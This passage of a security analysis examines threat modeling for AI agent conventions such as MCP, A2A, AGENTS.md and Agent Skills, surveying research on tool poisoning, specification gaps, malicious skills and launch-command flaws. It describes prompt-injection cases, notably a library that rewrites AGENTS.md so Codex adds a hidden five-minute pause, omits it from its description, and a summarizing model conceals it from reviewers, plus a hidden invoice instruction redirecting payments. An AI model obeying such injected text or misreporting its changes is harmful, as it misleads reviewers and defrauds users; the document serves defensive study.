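The guidelines also give reviewers little reason to ask for more detail on security. Their acceptance criteria are a working prototype, a clear benefit, community support, and a good fit with the roadmap and design principles. A weak explanation of the motivation is grounds for rejection by itself, but the guidelines include no such rule for a weak security section. The core maintainers can presumably still reject a proposal they consider dangerous, but an author reading the criteria would spend time on the prototype rather than the security section.

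Once the maintainers accept a proposal, its author writes the new text for the specification, and the SEP becomes a frozen record of the original design. The guidelines don't require the author to copy the security analysis into the specification, where implementers would see it. Sometimes the information gets there anyway. After SEP-2567 removed sessions, the best-practices page gained an entry on what an attacker can do with a stolen or guessed identifier for someone else's shopping basket. Under that entry, servers MUST NOT treat possession of the identifier as proof of identity.

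The rule applies only to changes, so it doesn't cover the base protocol. In MCP's basic design, a model reads tool descriptions written by strangers, which makes tool poisoning possible. Anthropic chose this design before the SEP process existed, so nobody has had to write a security statement for it, and a newcomer who read every SEP might not find an analysis of it.

The rule also doesn't cover the combined effect of many changes. *Key Changes* cites fourteen SEPs for the July 2026 release but lists no security analysis of the release as a whole. One of those SEPs lets a server mark its list of tools as "public", so that a shared cache can store the list and deliver it to many clients. Another stops the list from varying between connections, which makes such a cache more useful. If an attacker briefly controls a server, poisons a tool description and gives the list a long lifetime, the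 cache could go on delivering the poisoned description after the owner has repaired the server. The authors may have considered this, but the rule didn't require them to look beyond their own proposals or to consider how those proposals interact with the original design.

Outsiders attempted a combined analysis before the release took effect. Gal Meiri and a colleague at Akamai concluded that the new design removed some risks but gave developers new duties. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* likewise reported that important responsibilities were moving from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Akamai sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but the shopping basket example supports this one because each server now has to protect its own identifiers. Developers needed to know this when they upgraded,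 and an official analysis of the whole release would have been an obvious place to tell them.

### Does MCP lack normative security requirements?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has normative security requirements, meaning ones that an implementation must meet to conform. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the IETF), claims in its abstract and introduction that MCP has none. The claim is false as written, because when the draft appeared in June 2026, MCP had for a year required clients to name the intended server in token requests. The July release added more requirements.

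The claim would be fair if it were limited to what happens when a server carries out a tool call, which is Syed's main concern and an area where MCP has few precise rules. One example is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to fetch an address that the attacker can't reach directly. Text planted by the attacker might lead an agent's model to ask a server for a web page at the address of an internal company system. Checking the address in advance isn't enough, because a domain name can point to a harmless address during the check and an internal one a moment later. Syed would require servers to check again when they connect.

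MCP's *Tools* page does tell servers to validate all inputs, but that is too general to lead most developers to this check. The best-practices page describes the same trick with domain names and suggests a similar remedy, but only for clients and login providers that fetch addresses during authorization, not for servers that fetch web pages for an agent. A threat model that covered each component would probably have exposed this gap in the documentation of a known attack.

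Syed also describes the trust relationship more directly than MCP does. The host trusts the server to keep a tool's effects within proper limits, and the server trusts the host to send requests based on vetted inputs. Syed says both assumptions often fail in practice, so servers should treat everything in a tool call as untrusted. Syed built a scanner for these weaknesses but had tested it only on servers made for that purpose. One proposed rule forbids servers to process tool calls before the opening handshake, but MCP abolished that handshake the following month. The draft's requirements were never binding, and this version expired on 3 December 2026.

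### A2A's instructions

Section 13 of A2A's specification is long and largely binding. Its strongest part concerns access to tasks. An agent that works for several companies has to check on every request that the caller is allowed to see the task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project on infrastructure for agents, emphasises that this check comes before any query that might reveal whether the task exists. Otherwise a competitor could learn whether it exists from the difference between "not found" and "not allowed". The specification leaves each agent to define its own access rules and recommends documenting them.

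Much of the rest tells implementers what to do without explaining which attack they are preventing. For example, it tells them to rotate passwords and tokens, log failed logins and limit the rate of requests. Some instructions are precise, such as the list of internal network addresses that an agent should refuse to contact when it sends notifications. Others are too broad to test, such as the requirement that agents MUST comply with applicable data protection regulations.

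Section 13 never mentions prompt injection, although agents that use A2A constantly exchange text. The next section includes a form for registering A2A's message format with the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the lists of codes and names that internet protocols use. Under security considerations, the form states that implementations MUST "sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks". Developers know how to do this for older attacks such as SQL injection, but nobody can fully do it for prompt injection. A threat model would have to specify which attacks the requirement covers.

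A2A also lets agents sign their agent cards and recommends that clients check any signatures. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent has the skills it advertises. The gap that Lotfi and colleagues identified therefore remains even when every card has a valid signature.

The specification does, however, require security documentation from anyone who creates a custom binding, which is a way of carrying A2A messages over another kind of connection. The binding's specification "MUST address security considerations" and document how the binding handles authentication. A2A's maintainers evidently think this is reasonable to ask of outsiders, and a requirement for a threat model would ask the maintainers to do something similar, in more detail, for the protocol itself.

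### AGENTS.md

The official page for AGENTS.md does not discuss threats or trust. It does suggest "Security considerations" as one of five headings for a project's own file. A project might use that section to tell agents never to commit passwords, which is useful but does not address the dangers of the format itself. Kearns (2026) confirms in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* that the heading is optional.

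The closest thing to a security rule is the one for conflicting instructions. The file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence over files further away, and the user's explicit instructions override everything. This doesn't help if a malicious file tells an agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, because the user has probably said nothing that conflicts with it. The preference for the nearest file may also help an attacker, because someone who can write only to a subfolder can override the project's main file for work done there. Large projects can have many such files, and OpenAI's main repository has 88, according to the page.

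Abutbul (2025), in *When Your Repo Starts Talking*, criticises the AGENTS.md format for having no security model and no guidance for software that reads untrusted files. Both criticisms are correct. Abutbul also writes that the page supports letting AGENTS.md "drive unattended execution", which is an exaggeration. The page says only that agents will try to run the tests a project lists and fix any failures. This behaviour still deserves a warning, because a test command can run any program the project's author chooses, and someone who has just downloaded a stranger's project may not realise that the agent will run the command.

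### Agent Skills

The Agent Skills *Specification* has no security section, and none of the nine documents in the Agent Skills index is a security page. SkDD, a toolkit for working with skills, includes a copy of the specification from April 2026, *Agent Skills Specification (vendored snapshot)* (2026). That copy has no security section either, so no recent edit removed one.

The specification deals mostly with file names, lengths and folders. Its one field related to security is "allowed-tools", in which the author of a skill lists tools that are "pre-approved to run". The specification calls the field experimental and warns that support varies between agents. It doesn't say who gives the approval. If an agent accepted the list without checking it, the author of a malicious skill could approve the tools needed for the attack. When the specification launched, the programmer Simon Willison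 (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified" and gave this field as one example.

Agent Skills gives the clearest warning about injected instructions of the four conventions, in *Adding skills support*, a guide for people who build agents. Under "Trust considerations", the guide warns that skills in a project folder may come from an untrusted source, such as a freshly downloaded open-source project. It suggests loading them only if the user has marked the folder as trusted, so that the project can't silently insert instructions. This three-sentence passage identifies an attacker, a trust boundary and a defence. But it only asks builders to "consider" the defence, which works only if the user judges the project correctly.

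Other advice in the same guide would worsen the consequences of a bad judgement. When two skills have the same name, the guide says the project's version should replace the user's own, although the agent should log a warning. It also recommends letting the model read files in skill folders without asking the user, and keeping a skill's instructions in the conversation when the agent discards older text. Each recommendation makes legitimate skills work better, but together they would let a malicious skill replace a trusted one, have its supporting files read without a prompt and remain in effect for the rest of a long session. The guide doesn't discuss this combination, which would be easy to miss without considering what an attacker could do at each step.

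### Threats that cross from one convention to another

Even four good threat models could miss attacks that use several conventions at once. Syed calls one such pattern "protocol pivoting". In this pattern, an agent reads a document containing hidden instructions and uses an MCP tool to reach an internal service. It then delegates a task to another agent through A2A, and the second agent inherits the trust its partner has in the first. The second agent then negotiates with an outside company in the first agent's name. Defences designed for MCP alone would not stop the later steps. Syed offers no solution and leaves the subject for further analysis.

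Delivering skills through MCP creates a similar gap. The trust advice for Agent Skills covers skills that arrive in a project folder, but a remote MCP server can now supply them directly. Anyone writing a threat model for this extension would have to decide whether a user who trusts a server to report the weather should also trust it to instruct the agent.

Syed's draft proposes defences for MCP but doesn't call for agent conventions to include published threat models. The W3C's work comes closer. Its plan for a threat model of AI in the browser and its session on WebMCP both put threat analysis early, while the design can still change. But both cover only agents in browsers, and participation is voluntary.

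## Which failures of agent conventions would a threat model have caught?

A published threat model would probably have exposed several gaps in A2A's rules, and it could have settled much of the 2026 argument over how MCP starts local servers. It would have helped less against tool poisoning, and hardly at all against people who upload malicious skills to marketplaces. These failures differ in who could have prevented them. A specification-level gap remains even when everyone follows the rules, so it is up to the people who write the convention to fix it. An accepted risk is a danger that maintainers know about and decide to tolerate. A coding error is a mistake in one product. Malicious content is a tool, skill or file made to do harm, and it may follow the convention perfectly.

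### Eleven gaps in A2A's rules

Lotfi and colleagues looked for gaps in the A2A specification by testing its rules alone, without any product. In their September 2026 analysis, a language model turned the specification into 929 short formal statements. Software and then people checked these against the original text. Of the 929, 283 described how an exchange moves from one state to another, such as from a submitted task to one in progress. The researchers' system combined these 283 statements into a map of the paths the rules allow, with 37 states and 76 transitions.

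A model then searched the map for missing safeguards, such as a sensitive step with no check on who may take it. A candidate counted as a vulnerability only if it broke a security goal stated in the specification and no rule, even an optional one, prevented it. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automatic checks rejected one. Three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, rejected four that existing rules prevented, and found one duplicate.

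The map seems to have been essential. When the researchers gave a model only the specification and asked it for attacks, it proposed nine, and none passed the same checks. A full run of the system cost about $41 in model fees. But the reviewers judged only the candidates the system found, so nobody knows how many gaps it missed.

| Stage of the exchange | Gap in the rules | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
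| Finding an agent | Nobody verifies the skills an agent advertises | Secrecy and accuracy of data |
| Finding an agent | The rules do not settle whose signing keys to trust | Secrecy |
| Starting a task | One client can enter another client's conversation | Secrecy and accuracy |
| Carrying out a task | Updates can continue after a client loses its access | Secrecy |
| Carrying out a task | Results sent in pieces lack a check that the pieces are intact | Accuracy |
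| Carrying out a task | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Secrecy and accuracy |
| Carrying out a task | An agent can send notifications to an unverified address | Availability and secrecy |
| Pausing a task | An agent can widen its permissions when it asks for authorization | Secrecy and accuracy |
| Pausing a task | Agents further down a chain cannot tell who started it | Secrecy |
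| Pausing a task | Agents can delegate in a circle and wait for one another | Availability |
| Pausing a task | A paused task has no time limit | Availability |

One of the two gaps that the researchers consider most severe lets one client enter another's conversation. Suppose a law firm and a travel agency both send tasks to the same research agent. The agent keeps a running conversation with each client, which A2A calls a context, and the law firm's context includes details of a confidential merger. A2A requires the agent to check who is entitled to each task, but A2A has no such rule for contexts. If the travel agency starts a new task with the law firm's context identifier, the agent can accept it and draw on the merger details in its answer. The travel agency's messages also become part of the history that the agent uses in later answers to the law firm.

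This attack works only if the travel agency knows the identifier, and a careful developer could check who owns a context even if no rule requires it. The gap therefore does not show that any particular product is vulnerable.

The other gap in that pair occurs in chains of agents, where each agent knows only the identity of its immediate caller. If an agent three steps away needs a password for an outside service, its request travels back up the chain with no record of who asked or why. The user sees a request that appears to come from the first agent, and a malicious agent in the middle can keep whatever the user supplies.

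For these two gaps and the unverified skill claims, the researchers built formal models, which software can search for counterexamples. Each model included A2A's existing protections, and the software still found an attack. When the researchers added their proposed rule, the software no longer found the attack. The other eight findings rest on manual review, and the researchers left attacks on simulated groups of agents for future work.

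The researchers reported the two most severe gaps to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. They say they are working with the project's Technical Steering Committee to change the specification. The committee apparently accepts that the problem lies at least partly in the specification. MCP's maintainers took much longer to agree with their critics.

An ordinary threat model would perhaps have exposed about half of the eleven gaps. Anyone listing A2A's assets would probably have included conversations alongside tasks and asked who may read each. A2A's designers had already protected tasks with some care, so they understood the danger but missed one place where it applied. Anyone drawing three agents in a row, rather than two, would have noticed the question of identity. Authors following the IETF's 2003 guidelines would have considered denial of service, which includes tasks that wait forever.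 But finding the gaps that depend on the order of events might well have required a map like the researchers' own.

The evidence for MCP is older and less precise. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tried 17 types of attack on Anthropic and OpenAI products and the coding tool Cursor, and sorted the attacks by target (client, protocol, server or host). Attacks on the host succeeded in 58.3% to 81.7% of attempts, depending on the product, and *MCPSecBench* attributes this largely to implementation faults. It attributes the successful protocol attacks to the specification's lack of built-in protection.

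### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

To start an MCP server on the user's own computer, the host passes a command to MCP's software development kit (SDK), which runs it much as if the user had typed it. The host and server then exchange text through "stdio", the standard channels for this between programs on one machine. The developer or the user normally chooses the command in advance, but the company OX Security found many products in which somebody else could choose it.

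OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a "critical, systemic vulnerability" at the core of MCP. The official SDKs in every supported programming language run whatever command they receive. If the command does not start an MCP server, the developer gets an error, but only after the command has run. OX used this to run commands on six live commercial platforms. The company also submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine accepted it.

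The scale is harder to judge. OX counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated a total of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its headline figure of 150 million counts downloads of software packages, and a package is dangerous in this way only if the product built on it lets an outsider influence the command. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX's technical account, also distinguishes the intended use, where the command is fixed, from the "bad practice" of passing on a user's input.

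OX Security contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing product, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and said it believed the design "does represent a secure default". OX Security similarly reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", declined to change the architecture and regarded checking the input as the developer's responsibility.

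Most other companies responded similarly. SecurityWeek summarised their responses as inaction plus the suggestion that the behaviour was "by design". OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists Amazon, NVIDIA, LangChain, GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the companies that rejected its reports. Some argued that their product exists to let users run code. Others supplied only a connecting layer and held the developers who build on it responsible. Others pointed out that the code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. OX accepted the point about sandboxes but noted that an attacker could still use one for free computing power.

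Anthropic has a reasonable case, because a function for starting programs has to take a command, and a harmful command will start a harmful program. OX replied, in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks*, that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not each be expected to discover the danger. Its advisory supports this. OX's own findings led to more than ten entries in the public catalogue of security flaws, and the advisory also lists five findings from other researchers, who reported the same underlying problem in separate products during 2025 and 2026. When so many teams make the same mistake, the design or its documentation has probably contributed.

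OX asked for changes that would protect every product at once, but Anthropic declined. Under OX's proposal, developers would either define a list of permitted commands for users to choose from or set a flag in their code to confirm that they were allowing arbitrary commands. The flag would also have been a kind of documentation that developers could hardly have overlooked.

Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, complicates OX's argument. Its developers knew about the risk, so they permitted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these filters in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. OX concludes that filtering by individual products is not enough. But a list of permitted programs in the SDK could fail in the same way, unless it also specified the instructions each program receives.

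### What a written assumption would have settled

MCP's maintainers have since published something close to a threat model for this part of the protocol, in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which tells researchers what to report, rather than in the specification. According to the policy, the SDK does not defend a client and a local server against each other, because a malicious server can already execute any code "by virtue of being run". Reports showing only that one can crash the other are out of scope. The policy also refers to a longer list of intentional behaviours that the project does not treat as vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin reports that Anthropic added advice to use local servers with caution after hearing from OX, so the dispute seems to have improved the documentation.

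However, the boundary in that summary is between client and server, and in OX's cases the attacker was usually neither. In one case, a stranger opened a product's settings page on the web and entered a command. In another, a website owner used hidden text to get the coding tool Windsurf to edit its own MCP settings, and Windsurf then ran the attacker's command without another click.

One more sentence would have covered both by stating that anyone who can set the launch command controls the machine, so the host must let only the machine's owner set it. Under that assumption, the SDK behaves as intended when it runs the owner's command. A product that lets an anonymous visitor supply the command has a coding error, and so does Windsurf. Other coding tools require the user to approve the change to the settings, but OX found that users may approve it without knowing what it contains. The maintainers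 would have had to decide whether such approval counts as the owner setting the command.

OX could have accepted such a statement and still argued for a safer default, since the statement would not have shown that the design was wise. But the two sides would then have been arguing about that default, and the companies that received OX's reports could have sorted them more easily.

It is less clear that the statement would have prevented the coding errors. The security company Cantina points out that MCP's best-practices page already listed arbitrary code execution among the risks of local servers, and developers released vulnerable products anyway. But that warning is about servers the user downloads, and someone designing a settings page might not have realized it applied to their work. A more direct warning would probably have helped some developers. It might also have helped the Flowise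 team if it had explained that the instructions passed to a program can be as dangerous as the choice of program.

In guidance from May 2026, the US National Security Agency places this problem mainly in products, warning that some MCP implementations let an attacker's input reach places where code runs without suitable limits. Many other MCP failures are even more ordinary. The twelve threat categories in Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) include missing rate limits, insufficient logging and poor isolation from the network. A convention's threat model can give testers a list of such faults to look for, as OAuth's did, but someone still has to fix each product. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) demonstrates such testing by running the same attacks on a server before and after its developer hardens it and measuring the difference.

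### Tool poisoning, measured

MCP's maintainers know about tool poisoning, since they tell implementers to treat tool descriptions as untrusted. They have in effect accepted the risk without stating how much of it remains. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) measured how often the attack succeeds against models. Its 1,348 test cases, which language models drafted and people checked, are based on 45 working MCP servers with 353 real tools.

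In each case, the model was given the server's real tools and one extra tool with a poisoned description. It then received an ordinary user request, such as creating a file or sending an email. The attack succeeded if the model used one of the real tools to do what the attacker wanted. The model only had to read the poisoned tool's description, not run the tool. The attack is hard to notice because the only tool that runs is one the user already trusts.

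Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the lowest was 5.1%, for a mid-sized version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with reasoning switched off. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. Across the four sizes of Qwen3, the average was about 15% without reasoning and 45% with it. Models hardly ever recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. When attacks failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text.

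These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be very different for current ones. Wang and colleagues also recorded only the calls that the model tried to make, including details such as an email's recipient. They did not test a complete product, which might have asked the user for permission or blocked the call. On the other hand, they did not tailor their attacks to particular defences, as a determined attacker would. An attack's wording made a great difference. When they took malicious instructions from an older test designed for tool outputs and put them in tool descriptions, the success rate fell almost to zero.

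No document would have made those models more resistant, but a documented threat model could have given the makers of hosts more specific guidance than a general warning. The most successful type of attack, at 46.7%, left the choice of tool alone and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. To have a chance of catching a changed recipient, the user needs to see the address, not just "Allow this agent to send an email?" Wang and colleagues similarly recommend checking each planned call against the user's original request before it runs.

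A threat model can also exclude the problem openly. The software company HashiCorp offers an MCP server that connects agents to Vault, its store for passwords and other secrets. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* warns that a server's tools may change after the user has approved them and that a malicious server may override a trusted one's tools. It excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of the underlying AI model, so a customer who reads it knows that protection against them has to come from somewhere else. A similar statement in MCP's specification would be more useful because the specification covers far more products.

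### An AGENTS.md file rewritten by a library

Most software includes libraries, packages of code that other people wrote. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested whether a malicious library could take over a coding agent through AGENTS.md. The team wrote such a library and included it in a small program that printed a greeting. When OpenAI's Codex built the program, the library detected that it was running inside Codex and wrote its own AGENTS.md file.

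The developer had asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex followed the new file instead, adding a five-minute pause to the program and leaving the pause out of its description of the change. It also added a code comment with an instruction for other AI systems not to mention the pause, and the model that summarised the change for human reviewers followed that instruction. A reviewer who read only the summary would have believed Codex had changed the greeting.

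NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because a malicious library can already run its own code.

The attack differs from an ordinary compromised library because the agent writes its changes into the project's own code, where they would remain after the developer removed the library. The false summary also weakens the check that might have caught them. These are reasons to treat the attack as a distinct risk, although the demonstration involved only one agent and a library the team had written for the purpose.

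OpenAI may still have been right to accept the risk, but its answer was about Codex, and agents from many other companies read the same file. Those companies could all have learned from a threat model for AGENTS.md that any program able to write to the project folder can also instruct the agent. They could then have judged the risk for themselves and perhaps taken some of the precautions NVIDIA recommends, such as limiting who can change the file and raising an alert when it changes unexpectedly.

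### Malicious skills in the marketplaces

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for deliberately harmful skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, which list skills from public code repositories without central vetting. An automatic scan for suspicious patterns narrowed these to 4,287 candidates.

The researchers ran every candidate skill in an isolated container that held fake passwords and keys, and watched its behavior. Sending the fake passwords to an outside address, for example, was good evidence that a skill was malicious. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently compared what each of these did with what its documentation described, and together they confirmed 157 as malicious.

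That is about 0.16% of the collection, far below some other published figures. Liu and colleagues note that an earlier study flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and that a scanner from the network equipment company Cisco rated 10.7% as critical. Those tools look for risky patterns in code, which careless developers also produce. The 0.16% figure is better evidence of malice, but it is a minimum. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they stopped each container after 60 seconds, so they could have missed malicious code that waited longer to act.

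Some of the skills stole data by running code from elsewhere, and others hijacked the agent through instructions hidden in their documentation. One actor produced just over half of the 157 skills, mostly by using a template to imitate well-known brands. The registries removed all of them after the researchers reported them.

Later surveys found more malicious skills. *MalSkills* (2026) used a different detection program on skills from seven registries and flagged 620, of which manual review confirmed 400. Of those 400, 262 were in three registries that already claimed to check for malicious skills, one of them with tools from three security companies, including Snyk. The operators of those registries did not need a threat model to know that skills could be dangerous, since they were already looking for malicious ones, but they still missed these.

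The attacks are mostly familiar. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, another registry, and concluded that most were conventional malware repackaged as skills, from a few large campaigns. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) analysed 82 skills that hid a harmful purpose behind an innocent description. In 34 of them, the setup instructions installed malicious software. The other main goal was to steal passwords and keys. A minority of skills attacked the agent itself, for instance by rewriting its identity and goals.

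A published threat model might have influenced the format's designers, though it would not have discouraged the people who made these skills. One skill that Liu and colleagues describe presents itself as a calculator but secretly gives an outsider control of the user's machine, which it can do because skills usually run with all of the user's permissions. If the designers had treated a skill's publisher as a possible attacker, they might have required each skill to declare which files and connections it needs. The agent could then have blocked this skill's connection to the outsider, since a calculator doesn't need internet access. A threat model that described the danger would not have prevented the attack without such a requirement and agents that enforced it.

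### A tally

| Failure | Kind | What a published threat model would probably have changed |
|---|---|---|
| A2A conversations without an owner, identity lost along a chain, tasks that wait forever | Specification-level gap | The rules, if the authors had written it before release |
| A2A gaps that depend on the order of events | Specification-level gap | Uncertain, as these may need formal analysis |
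| MCP's SDKs run any launch command | Accepted risk | The dispute over what counts as a flaw, but not necessarily the design |
| Products that let strangers set the launch command | Coding error | Some of the errors, where developers had not seen the danger |
| Flowise's inadequate filter | Coding error | Possibly the filter, if the text covered the instructions passed to a program |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Accepted risk | The precautions that hosts take, but not how models respond |
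| AGENTS.md rewritten by a library | Accepted risk | How many agent makers knew about it |
| Malicious skills | Malicious content | Nothing by itself |

The tally benefits from hindsight, because once someone has described a failure, it is easy to name the sentence that would have prevented it. A threat model for A2A could have omitted conversations, just as OAuth's 71-page threat model omitted four serious attacks.

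The malicious skills matter more than the other rows because they were real attacks on ordinary users. In every other row, researchers found the weakness by analysis or staged the attack themselves. Documentation would have done less to prevent the malicious skills than any other failure in the table.

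## What would a threat model for an agent convention contain?

A threat model for an agent convention has to specify who can write text that the agent reads and what the agent can do after reading it. Designers of most internet protocols can ignore these questions. Several research groups have tried to answer them for MCP, A2A and Agent Skills. Their lists of attacks are useful, but outsiders can't decide which attacks a convention should guarantee protection against or who has to stop them. A short document can specify both, even though nobody can fully prevent prompt injection.

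### Why the internet's standard attacker does not fit

Suppose a company's agent reads the invoices that arrive by email and prepares the payments. One invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to pay a different bank account. The agent prepares a payment to the wrong account, even though the email really came from the supplier, the connection was encrypted, nobody altered the message in transit, and the company's computers have no virus.

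This breaks the assumption in the IETF's 2003 guidelines that the computers at each end are sound. The company's agent was sound until it read the invoice, and it will be sound again in a new conversation that doesn't include the invoice. In between, it carried out the attacker's instructions using permissions the company had given it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, argues that even established AI risk frameworks assume components follow predefined logic, whereas MCP lets a language model make decisions that affect security.

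Authentication also helps less than usual. It can show which supplier sent the invoice, but not whether the supplier is honest or whether somebody else wrote part of the text. The Coalition for Secure AI criticises MCP for assuming "an optimistic trust model" between client and server.

Catalogues of known attacks have a similar problem. MITRE ATT&CK, which many security teams use, describes what attackers do to computers, such as reading files or opening network connections. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that tool poisoning would have to go under "supply chain compromise", although it works quite differently. A defender who looked there would probably find more about checking software packages than about reading tool descriptions.

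A threat model for an agent convention should keep the six standard network attacks, because an unencrypted connection to a remote server would expose everything the agent sends. It should also include an assumption about the agent's language model. The simplest is that the model will sometimes follow instructions in any text it reads. Designers can then ask what the software around the model would still prevent.

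### STRIDE and other ways of finding threats

Microsoft developed STRIDE to help people find threats systematically. Users draw the parts of a system and the data that passes between them, then check each part for six kinds of threat, whose initials form the name. For the server that provides the get_weather tool, they might ask these questions.

| Kind of threat | Question about the weather server |
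|---|---|
| Spoofing | Could another server pose as this one? |
| Tampering | Could somebody change the tool's description? |
| Repudiation | Could a caller deny having made a request, because nobody kept a record? |
| Information disclosure | Could an outsider learn which places a user asks about? |
| Denial of service | Could a flood of requests stop the server from answering? |
| Elevation of privilege | Could a caller do things that only the operator may do? |

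*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies STRIDE to five parts of an MCP system: the host and client, the model, the server, the data and tools behind it, and the service that issues access tokens. It lists 57 threats, mostly tampering and information disclosure. Only one, insufficient logging, is classed as repudiation. The researchers took most of the threats from existing lists and sorted them into STRIDE's six categories, so the low count for repudiation probably reflects gaps in those lists rather than good record-keeping by agents.

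STRIDE also fits prompt injection awkwardly. Huang and colleagues class it as tampering, but the invoice reached the agent exactly as its author wrote it. They put SQL injection in the same class, although programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection. STRIDE helps designers identify threats, but they still have to work out which threats have a remedy.

Huang and colleagues ranked the threats with another Microsoft method, DREAD, which scores each threat out of ten on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Prompt injection scored the maximum of 50, and tool poisoning 46.5. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and some are hard to defend. Exposing configuration files that contain access keys scored 10, or "low", partly because they gave it zero for both damage and affected users. Mismatched data formats between client and server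 scored 33, or "high". Most security engineers would surely rank the exposed keys higher.

Shen and colleagues began with the MCP specification instead. They divided the protocol into four surfaces (user interaction, client, protocol and server) and asked what an attacker could "control, inject, forge, or exhaust" at each. They then compared the results with existing frameworks and dropped every threat that nobody had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. They sorted the remaining 38 into five groups by remedy, so that threats requiring checks on tool descriptions, for instance, are separate from those requiring proof of a server's identity.

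Dropping untried threats makes sense for a company deciding what to defend first, but less sense for the designers of a convention, who need to think of attacks before anyone performs them. It might have excluded most of the eleven gaps that Lotfi and colleagues found in A2A, because the researchers had not yet tried the attacks on working agents.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares four protocols: MCP; A2A; Agora, in which agents negotiate their own message formats; and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which gives each agent a cryptographic identity. The paper adapts a method from NIST, the US standards agency, to score twelve weaknesses across the setup, operation and updating of a system. Each score is the weakness's likelihood multiplied by its impact, both rated from one to three.

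ANP did best on identity, but no protocol was low-risk throughout. The ratings are judgements about designs, because there were too few incidents to count. Prompt injection isn't among the twelve weaknesses, so a protocol could get an excellent rating without addressing it.

The Coalition for Secure AI sorted its 34 threats by how closely they depend on MCP. It considers seven specific to the protocol and eight familiar but different or worse in MCP. The other 19 are conventional, such as stolen passwords and missing limits on message size, so more than half the list could come from existing documents. The coalition also describes separate risks for a server on the user's own machine, a remote server with one customer and a remote server shared by many, so readers with different setups would find different parts useful.

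### Which attempt comes closest

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete threat model of the five. Its attacker can publish skills under any identity, change them after people have installed them, and control web pages that a skill uses, but can't alter the AI model, break encryption or force anyone to install a particular skill. The threat model excludes attacks on the AI model itself and faults in the operating system, among other things. The paper also lists what the skill format assumes without checking: that a skill's description is accurate, that its files are the ones the user approved, and that one approval covers every later use.

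They then followed a skill from creation through distribution and installation to use, and found 19 kinds of attack. They attributed seven to the specification, six to choices it leaves to the makers of agents, and six to the way people distribute skills. Maintainers need this information most, because it separates the problems they can fix from those they can only warn about.

The "allowed-tools" field shows why the distinction matters. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code applies the field when deciding which tools a skill may use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. Both behaviours conform to the specification, which doesn't define how an agent must use the field. A company could therefore test a restricted skill in one product and run it without the restriction in another.

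| Analysis | Subject | Method | Threats | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MCP | Sort known threats by STRIDE and score them | 57 | Which threats the specification could prevent |
| Shen and colleagues | MCP | Examine the protocol and keep threats that someone has carried out | 38 | Threats nobody has tried |
| Coalition for Secure AI | MCP | Sort threats by how specific they are to MCP | 34 | A ranking by severity |
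| Li and colleagues | Agent Skills | Follow a skill from creation to use | 19 | Attacks on the model itself |
| Anbiaee and colleagues | MCP, A2A, Agora, ANP | Multiply likelihood by impact | 12 | Prompt injection |

The number of threats in a threat model is a poor measure of its coverage, because some teams divide threats more finely than others. Shen and colleagues, for example, count direct and indirect prompt injection separately because the two require different detection methods.

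All five analyses include attackers who imitate a trusted name, and tools or skills that turn malicious after the user approves them. Four also treat the missing boundary between data and instructions as a basic cause of attacks. But the analyses are not all independent. Huang and colleagues based many of their scores on a list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities from the security company Adversa AI. Shen and colleagues cite the same list, and someone from Adversa AI helped lead the Coalition for Secure AI's work.

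None of the five is mainly about AGENTS.md. More importantly, all five come from outsiders. An outsider can show that an attack works, but only the people responsible for a convention can declare that attack out of scope or require agent makers to prevent it.

### A threat model for an instruction file

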